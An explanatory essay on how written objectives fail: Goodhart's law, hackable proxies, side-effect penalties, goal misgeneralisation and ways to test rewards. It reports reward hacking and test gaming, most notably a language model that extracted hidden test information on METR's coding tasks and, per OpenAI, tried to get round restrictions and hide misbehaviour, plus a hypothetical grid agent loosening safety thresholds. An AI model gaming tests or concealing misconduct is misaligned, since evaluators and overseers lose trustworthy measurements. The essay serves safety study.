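A state is efficient if nobody can increase one of its attributes without reducing another. Cross and colleagues proved that, when the range of possible states is bounded, an objective that rises with every attribute can still lead to a state worth η or less if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less. In their example, a restaurant's agent counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

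They also considered a designer who tests whether the agent's values match a person's. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. Its values match the person's exactly for three settings, but it gives its highest value to the fourth, where the trains crash. Where the possible states form a continuous range, an agent can pass any test that allows some small rate of error and still have a narrow spike of high value at the worst state, which a powerful enough optimiser will find.

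Cross and colleagues admit that such a spike is unnatural, and that they proved only that these objectives exist. Their model leaves out how likely training is to produce each possible objective, so they cannot estimate how often it would produce one of these. The result is a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as proof of safety, but it does not show that high agreement is usually misleading.

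### Goodhart's law and unhackable proxies

People usually call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it happens. The household illustrates one, in which a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down at extremes. A measure may also be noisy, so that the option with the highest reading is often just the one whose reading was raised most by error. Someone may change the measure without changing what it stands for, as when the broom lifts the float in the cauldron instead of adding water. Or another party with different aims may exploit the measure's use as a target.

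In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot avoid the conditions for Goodhart's law. Nobody can write down their intentions perfectly. Even if somebody could, a trained model would not satisfy the objective exactly, because its size and training data are limited and the search for the best settings is imperfect. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how hard they optimise, since nobody can tell beforehand where more optimisation starts to do harm. The premises are sound, but not knowing where the turning point lies does not show that it is close, and for the household it came after food had quadrupled.

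One can also ask whether any proxy is completely safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π collects on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that improving the score never makes the real result worse.

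They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rewarded rooms. If he rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to him. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any one that he includes. The apprentice's first rule fails this test, because the books he left out are worth ten times as much as the cauldron he included.

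Even the proxy with two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its score and true value are both 0.5. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so its score is 0.4 and its true value is 1.4. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the score but greatly lowers the true value. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

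This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, and a random policy can adjust those frequencies by any small amount. Unless the two functions weight the frequencies in the same proportions, some small adjustment will raise one total and lower the other. For a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy always avoids these trivial cases, though a designer may not find it useful.

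Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by David Abel and colleagues that rewards based only on the current situation cannot produce every ranking of policies. Suppose the broom makes a trip each morning and each afternoon, and the apprentice wants it to use the same door for both but doesn't care which. The reward can depend on the time of day and the door. If m is the morning reward and a is the afternoon reward, with E and W for the east and west doors, the two acceptable policies score m_E + a_E and m_W + a_W, and the two unacceptable ones score m_E + a_W and m_W + a_E. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

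The apprentice can solve this by having the broom record which door it used in the morning and basing the afternoon's reward on that. He could also give up his indifference and reward the east door both times, since a reward function can make any single way of behaving the best one. A designer who uses step-by-step rewards therefore has to decide both what the machine keeps track of and what it counts.

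### How much a designer would have to write

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how much information a safe objective needs. They studied consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how they came about. (The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.) Their agent knows its environment and always picks the policy with the highest expected score. For its results to reach a given safety threshold on average, they proved, the objective must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

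bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what the agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because a designer cannot know beforehand which outcomes will be possible, and so has to provide for many that will never arise.

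Suppose the best outcomes are worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an unrelated objective would achieve 0.001 (strictly, this figure is the average plus half the standard deviation). D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could manage. The minimum becomes unmanageable only if good outcomes are far rarer or each outcome is far harder to bring about.

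Marklund and colleagues think real cases are like that. They suggest that for a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. This estimate seems too high because it is based on the length of a full description. The theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, which could be much less if most details make no difference.

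The proof by Marklund and colleagues also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences do have patterns, so anyone who learns that the apprentice minds soaked spell books can guess that he would mind soaked maps. The theorem extends to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, but the groups must still be unrelated to one another. It shows that an objective without such patterns would take a very long description to specify, but not how much the patterns in real preferences would shorten that description.

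*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a designer may not know what to write. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of the facts, such as whether the library floor slopes towards the shelves. Specification uncertainty remains when the designer could in principle write everything down but has not had time. The paper treats all uncertainty about a designer's own preferences as specification uncertainty. On this view, Yudkowsky's missing terms could all be written down, though it would take a very long time. That may be optimistic, because people do not always have settled preferences about situations they have never considered.

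### When an incomplete objective does harm

An incomplete objective does harm only if the highest-scoring actions available to the machine where it operates are harmful, and none of these results shows that this is true of any particular objective. The household with a guaranteed 2 units of everything is safe with a proxy that counts only food. Likewise, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that whether machines will gather resources or resist being switched off depends on the system and the constraints on it.

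The definitions can also exaggerate the danger. Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies the wrong way round, even if the machine would never move from one to the other. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers cannot tell from this whether the machine's behaviour will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use a narrower definition, which counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy does worse, by the true reward, than some ordinary policy the designer could have used instead, such as typical human driving. Designers have a better chance of avoiding reward hacking in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, its method of correcting a reward avoids it.

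Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare the outcome with what would happen if nobody switched the machine on, and they call the value of that alternative the baseline value. Their orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human wishes, as if people had never arranged anything to suit themselves. An outcome is catastrophic to the degree that its value falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In a small simulated grid, they calculated a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have undone half of what people had gained. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but comes nowhere near causing a catastrophe. They also observe, in their paper on consequentialist objectives, that most published cases of reward hacking were benign and that designers could usually fix the objective.

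The objection correctly refutes any claim that every incomplete objective is dangerous. But designers can rely on it only if they know which actions the machine might find, and a more capable machine will find more. Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can correct any single failure after discovering it, but cannot list every possible failure in advance. Their example is a coding agent that an energy company scores on how few power cuts occur. Most cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. This improves its score but increases the risk of a major blackout.

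One sensible response, which Soares recommended, is to start with goals of limited scope, as engineers do with other safety-critical software, and leave the rest of morality for later. A narrow task in a controlled setting leaves fewer ways for a term omitted from the utility function to matter.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting can instead penalise change in general. The usual form is

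score = task score − β × d(s, b),

where s is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β determines how much the difference matters. The two best-known versions measure what the machine's actions do to its future options. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, and Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli later proposed attainable utility preservation.

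Relative reachability penalises the machine for cutting off states that it could have reached from the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b → x) − R(s → x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s → x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the machine could get from s to x, where 0 means it never could. In the simplest version, R is 1 for every state the machine can eventually reach.

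Suppose the workshop has four states, with the cauldron full or empty and the books dry or soaked. The broom can fill and empty the cauldron, but nobody can restore soaked books. From the baseline, with an empty cauldron and dry books, the broom can reach all four states. Filling the cauldron cuts off none of them, so the penalty is 0. Soaking the books cuts off the two states with dry books, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. The library route has an even chance of soaking the books, so its expected penalty is 0.25. With β = 1, it scores 0.96 − 0.25 = 0.71, while the courtyard route still scores 0.90. The broom therefore takes the courtyard route, even though the apprentice never mentioned the books. If he sets β below 0.24, the library route scores higher again.

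Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the machine does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the machine could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best on that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary goals are dusting the books and sweeping the floor, each worth 1 if the broom does nothing now. The library route reduces the value it can expect from dusting to 0.5 and does not affect sweeping. The penalty is 0.5/2 = 0.25, as before.

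The absolute value bars in this formula mean that gains in ability also count. A broom that takes the key to the spell cupboard can do better at almost any goal, so the formula penalizes it. Relative reachability ignores such gains, although Russell's argument suggests that they are among the side effects most worth preventing.

If the baseline is the workshop as it was at dawn, the broom is also penalized for changes that other people make. It can then improve its score by stopping the cook from slicing the bread, because nobody can put a loaf back together. A better baseline is the workshop as it would have been if nobody had enchanted the broom, since the cook would have sliced the bread anyway. But this baseline can go wrong when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the apprentice rewards the broom for plugging a leak above the bookshelf. Without the broom, the books would have got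 wet. If the penalty covers every difference from the baseline, the broom can plug the leak, collect its reward, and then soak the books to make the workshop match the baseline.

Designers can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the formula for attainable utility preservation. Once the leak is plugged, doing nothing leaves the books dry, so the broom loses points for soaking them. The comparison must include delayed effects. If the broom opens a sluice and the flood arrives an hour later, a penalty that covers only the next few seconds will miss it. The broom still receives no penalty when the water arrives, because doing nothing at that point would not prevent the flood. Doing nothing may also be dangerous, as it is for a broom halfway down the stairs with a full bucket.

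Neither penalty reflects how much people care about a change. In the simple version of relative reachability, a permanent change to any feature with two possible values cuts off half of all states and incurs a penalty of 0.5, whether the feature is the sorcerer's library or an old dishcloth. The designer could give important states more weight, but he would then have to write down what is important, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Attainable utility preservation penalizes damage to the library only if the auxiliary goals depend on the library in some way. Those goals may also discourage the job itself. If one of them is to keep the cauldron dry, filling it incurs a penalty, and with a high enough β the broom will stand still. A clever broom might also avoid the penalty by enchanting a second broom to do the damage, which would leave the first broom's abilities much the same.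 Researchers have mostly tested these penalties in small simulated grids, where they can list every state and doing nothing is safe, so success there is weak evidence that the penalties would work in a real workshop.

Even a perfect penalty could prevent a robot from helping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if a robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement for the person. In the household example, this makes the robot safe but useless, because all the benefit has to come from trading one good for another. Heating and medicine stay at 5.5 units each, which leaves only 1 unit of the budget for food, so the household remains at 3.41 and never reaches 4.16.

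Their solution is for the person to keep changing the objective. They measure how much the person would gain from more of each attribute, per unit of resources. In the household, this is 1 divided by the amount of the good. Counting only food was reasonable at the start, when the figure was 1 for food and 0.18 each for heating and medicine, but not after food reached 4 units and all three figures were equal. In each round, the person tells the robot to trade between the goods with the highest and lowest figures and leave everything else alone. In the first round, the robot trades between food and heating, which leaves 3.25 units of each and 5.5 of medicine, with a utility of 4.06. In the second, it trades between food and medicine, which leaves 4.375 units of each and 3.25 of heating, with a utility of 4.13. Further rounds approach 4 units of each good.

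The person can do this without writing a complete objective, but must know which goods are scarcest at each point. The robot must also accept each new objective without interfering. Without the freeze on other goods, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could guarantee improvement only by also assuming that the robot does not waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. Wiener raised this concern about speed in 1959.

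## How written objectives fail in trained systems, and how to test one

Theorems about incomplete objectives establish what can go wrong, but finding out what training does with a faulty objective in practice takes experiments. Researchers have been running such experiments for years, often by accident, and mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

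### The boat race

Most people assume that the aim of the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained using those points as its reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, timing each one to hit the targets as they came back, while its boat caught fire and ran into others. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without having to finish the course.

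Nobody could have found this fault by reading the scoring rule alone, because the fault also depended on the shape of the course. The same rule might have produced a boat that raced if there had been no lagoon, or if the targets had been a little further apart.

Points for targets are an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal so that an agent can learn the task more easily. Google DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". To meet that condition, a designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and rewards only changes in it:

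shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is the distance the boat has covered along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Rewards for reducing hunger cancel in the same way when an animal starves itself and then eats. The formula protects only against faults in the shaping, so it does not correct a wrong reward for the final result.

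### Faulty rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do better with a poor reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each task and wrote nine faulty proxies in all. Some proxies included the right quantities with the wrong weights, some replaced a quantity with a similar one, and one measured traffic over too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

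For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden, because at a certain size the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a slip road. A model of human driving controls most of them, and the agent controls the rest. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the slip road.

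Suppose there are 20 cars. If the last one merges, they all travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays where it is, the other 19 can travel at 25, and the average over all 20 is 19 × 25 / 20 = 23.75. Staying put therefore raises the proxy, even though the person in the last car never gets to work.

Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward accounted for the political backlash against restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was based on cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and the safer treatment cost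 more. A patient who could afford it might well prefer it.

Not every faulty proxy did harm. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and judged it by the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both the reward and the score rose. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

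To check whether the harmful proxies were simply bad measures, Pan and colleagues also compared the proxy reward with the true reward over 30 runs of a single policy. The two were positively correlated in three of the four settings. The exception was the highway setting that used average speed as the proxy. A correlation like this describes the behaviour a policy already produces, and more training can lead to behaviour where it no longer holds.

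The researchers designed these proxies to be faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The experiments show that extra capability can make a faulty reward more harmful, and that the change can come with little warning.

### Loopholes nobody planned

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them in new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. Some are successes, such as a brilliant move in the board game Go that professional players first took for a mistake, but many others are reward hacking. Because the cases were chosen for being surprising, they are little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but they give a good idea of what to look for.

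Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, although they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. When the reward is flawed, the agent stays within the rules but earns points for the wrong thing. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the aim is to bring an amulet back from the bottom of the dungeon. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for that would learn nothing, so researchers use the game's score, which also rises when a player kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster.

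A similar fault appeared in the game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units had shields that slowly repaired themselves. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again.

The same researchers also trained agents without rewarding damage, and the rewards rose as they had hoped. But when they watched the battles, they saw the agents running outside the area that the training software controlled, where the game's own computer player took over and fought quite well. The reward for winning was sensible, but the environment let the agents win without learning to fight, so the researchers repaired the boundary and left the reward unchanged.

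Rewards for curiosity can fail too. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent left the first house quickly but then stayed in the starting town, near some animated water and flowers, because their movement kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

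Whidden could fix his reward because the fault was obvious. Dharna and colleagues advise researchers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. This seems right for complicated tasks, where it may be much harder to work out what is attracting the agent.

### A language model on coding tests

All the agents so far learned a narrow task from scratch. Dharna and colleagues argue that reward hacking persists in language models, even though they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which might be expected to teach them what a test is for. One of their examples is code that passes its tests but contains security holes. That example is weak on its own, because a programmer can leave a hole by accident.

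Stronger evidence comes from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In June it published its attempt to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses them to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

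METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

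| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these rules shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions but discards evidence from several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR therefore did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

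METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often the model cheats. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model tried to get round restrictions or conceal its misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Sol's behaviour fits the definition of reward hacking if the written objective is "pass the tests". But METR tested the finished model, so its results do not show where the behaviour came from. Training may have rewarded cheating directly, or it may have rewarded honest work and still produced a model that aims to pass tests by any means.

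### Three faults that look alike

An agent that does the wrong thing could have any of three faults, and it can be hard to tell which from its behavior alone. The written objective may be wrong. The objective may be right, but training may have produced a different goal. Or the agent may just be bad at the task.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports clear examples of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and got to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

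The reward was correct and the agent was good at the game, but it had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. To check that it wasn't heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest value to standing just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent's behavior and being next to the wall in its reward predictions.

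Langosco and colleagues point out that a tester can tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by putting the agent in a situation where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, then working out the agent's score under the written reward.

| Fault | Written reward in the new situation | Behaviour | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | High | Skilful, but not what the designer wanted | Rewrite the reward |
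| Goal misgeneralisation | Low | Skilful, but directed at something else | Vary the training situations |
| Incompetence | Low | Gets stuck, wanders or fails at basic steps | Train more or improve the method |

The circling boat scored higher than human players, so its reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent scored low because it ran past the coin, but it dodged enemies skillfully, so it was not simply incompetent. To diagnose Sol's cheating, one would have to score the same runs with the reward that OpenAI used in training.

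It can be hard to judge whether behaviour is skilful. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid by comparing how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no destination. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to the wrong square, and a 0.07 probability when it got stuck. The calculation needs a list of every goal the agent might have, and it soon becomes impossible in bigger environments.

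More varied training often helps. When 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, an agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end learned the correct goal after further learning on the changed levels, without being told its reward there. More variation was needed in mazes, where an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

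A designer also has to guess what to vary. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the gem was the wrong choice only because the designer intended otherwise. One could call this a gap in the specification instead of a failure of learning. Dharna and colleagues take a similar view, treating the reward and the environment as jointly specifying the task.

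### How practitioners write rewards

Most practitioners write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning specialists and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight papers on self-driving cars whose authors described their process. It also found that only one paper in ten fully stated its reward function and related settings, such as the discount factor, so readers could seldom check the others.

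Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

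The simplest reward function gave 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

The researchers tested each participant's reward by calculating the best policy under it and comparing how long that policy and the best policy under the simple answer kept the agent fed. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed with food and water in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner layout, the best policy under each of the other 53% was not the one the participant wanted.

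The usual mistake was to ask how good each situation was, and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1.0 for being both. The order looks reasonable. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent becomes thirsty after ten steps. A trip to the food and back brings:

9 × 0.3 + 1 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = −5.3

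An agent that spends the same 19 steps drinking gets 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. Under this participant's reward, the best policy was to stand by the water and drink for ever. Like this participant, most participants (83%) considered how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had abandoned an earlier reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they produced, then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. On a scale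 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the old and new rankings scored only 0.04 to 0.12.

Most of these people were students, and each had an hour to work on the same toy problem. With more time, they would probably have caught some of their mistakes. But real tasks rarely have only four numbers to choose or a correct answer to compare them with.

### Ranking sample runs

A designer can check for these faults before relying on an objective. The easiest way is to collect some trajectories (records of what an agent did in a run), rank them by hand, and compare that ranking with the order of their scores under the objective.

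Suppose the apprentice trains his broom by giving it one point for each bucket of water it pours into the cauldron. He writes down five ways the day might go.

| The broom's day | Apprentice's order | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Carries ten buckets through the courtyard and fills the cauldron | 1 | 10 |
| Carries six buckets through the courtyard | 2 | 6 |
| Carries one bucket, then keeps scooping it out and pouring it back | 3 | 200 |
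| Stays in the cupboard | 4 | 0 |
| Carries ten buckets through the library and soaks the books | 5 | 10 |

If he had thought only of the full cauldron, the six buckets and the cupboard, the points would have matched his order exactly. Over all five days, they match it on only five of the ten pairs. The scooping has the same cause as the boat's circling. He can remove it by giving a point when the water level rises by a bucket and taking one away when it falls by a bucket, but he still needs a term for the books.

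The check misses any behaviour that the sample leaves out, and people tend to think of ordinary behaviour when choosing the sample. It also depends on how good their judgements are. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences over trajectories, and warns that the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

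People can also misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through one camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera, so that the hand only seemed to grasp the object. The researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

### Searching for high scores with bad results

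The next check is for runs the designer would not have thought of. The designer trains an agent on the draft objective in a simulator and watches the runs with the highest scores. Colleagues who did not write the objective can also try to find ways to cheat it. The known cases suggest starting with actions that can be repeated for points, places where the software's control ends, anything random that counts as progress, and ways to change a measurement without changing what it measures, as with the broom and the float in the cauldron.

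In a simple enough world, the designer can calculate the best policy exactly for several layouts, as Booth and colleagues did. Because the policy is calculated rather than learned, any failure comes from the objective and not from poor learning. Several layouts are needed because participants who tested only neighbouring corners would have missed the failures in opposite corners.

A failed search is weak evidence of safety, because a stronger agent may find something the search missed. The simulator may also differ from the real world. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. It discovered movements that stopped monsters' fireballs from forming, but these would have been useless in the real game.

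The opposite problem arises when the real world contains something the simulator leaves out. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Some high-scoring circuits turned out to be radio receivers that picked up signals from nearby computers, which a simulation of the circuit alone would not have included.

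### Raising the pressure in steps

A flaw in the objective may cause trouble only in more capable agents, so a designer can start with a weak agent and strengthen it in stages, checking at each stage both its score and whether it produces the result the designer wants. If the score keeps rising while the result gets worse, optimising the objective further is doing harm.

A test should vary more than the size of the network. Pan and colleagues also changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions, and the quality of its information. In traffic control, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a designer who stopped early would have approved the proxy.

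The main weakness of this check is that it can miss sudden changes. Networks of three sizes might all merge properly onto the highway, while a fourth size might stop on the slip road. It is safest to assume that a good result applies only to the strengths tested.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already approved. On each task, they calculated how often their detectors gave a problematic agent a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, where random guessing would score 50%. Their best result was 88.9%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so none was reliable enough to use alone.

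### Keeping one measure back

The last check uses a measure that was not part of training. In the highway example, this could be journey time. Bird and Layzell used an oscilloscope and found that the signal from a circuit with a near-perfect score was fluctuating rapidly.

The designer should apply this measure in changed situations as well as familiar ones. If the coin stays at the right-hand end, the CoinRun agent will score well on every measure. When an agent scores badly on this measure, its score under the written reward will help the designer identify which of the three faults is responsible.

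A measure stops being independent if people keep revising the reward until the agent scores better on that measure, because they are then using it to train the agent by hand. It helps to reserve some situations for a final test and use them only once. The agent also must not have access to the measure. Sol found ways to extract information about METR's tests even though they were hidden.

An independent measure may miss the same things as the objective. A second speed sensor on the highway would also show traffic moving faster, because it too would not record the cars on the slip road. In real applications, the true result may also be available only occasionally or not at all, as Pan and colleagues note for traffic and public health.

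A fall in detected cheating could mean that developers have fixed a language model's objective or that the model has become better at hiding it when it cheats. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It said it could become more concerned if later models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that distinguishing a fixed objective from better hiding requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

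## Writing a stopping condition

An objective can reward exactly the right result and still give the agent no reason to stop. The apprentice's objective gives 1 point if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm. More water earns nothing extra, but the broom keeps pouring because it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full.

### Why a full cauldron is not enough

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, attributes the flood to the difference between utility and expected utility. Utility reaches its maximum of 1 once there is enough water. But the broom chooses its actions by expected utility, which here is the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full enough by 1 pm. That probability never reaches 1, because the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory of the morning's trips may be corrupt. Soares adds that the cauldron might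 leak, or that "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure of success once it has filled the cauldron, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt.

| Extra bucket | Belief before | Belief after | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| Second | 0.9995 | 0.99975 | 0.00025 |
| Third | 0.99975 | 0.999875 | 0.000125 |
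| Fourth | 0.999875 | 0.9999375 | 0.0000625 |

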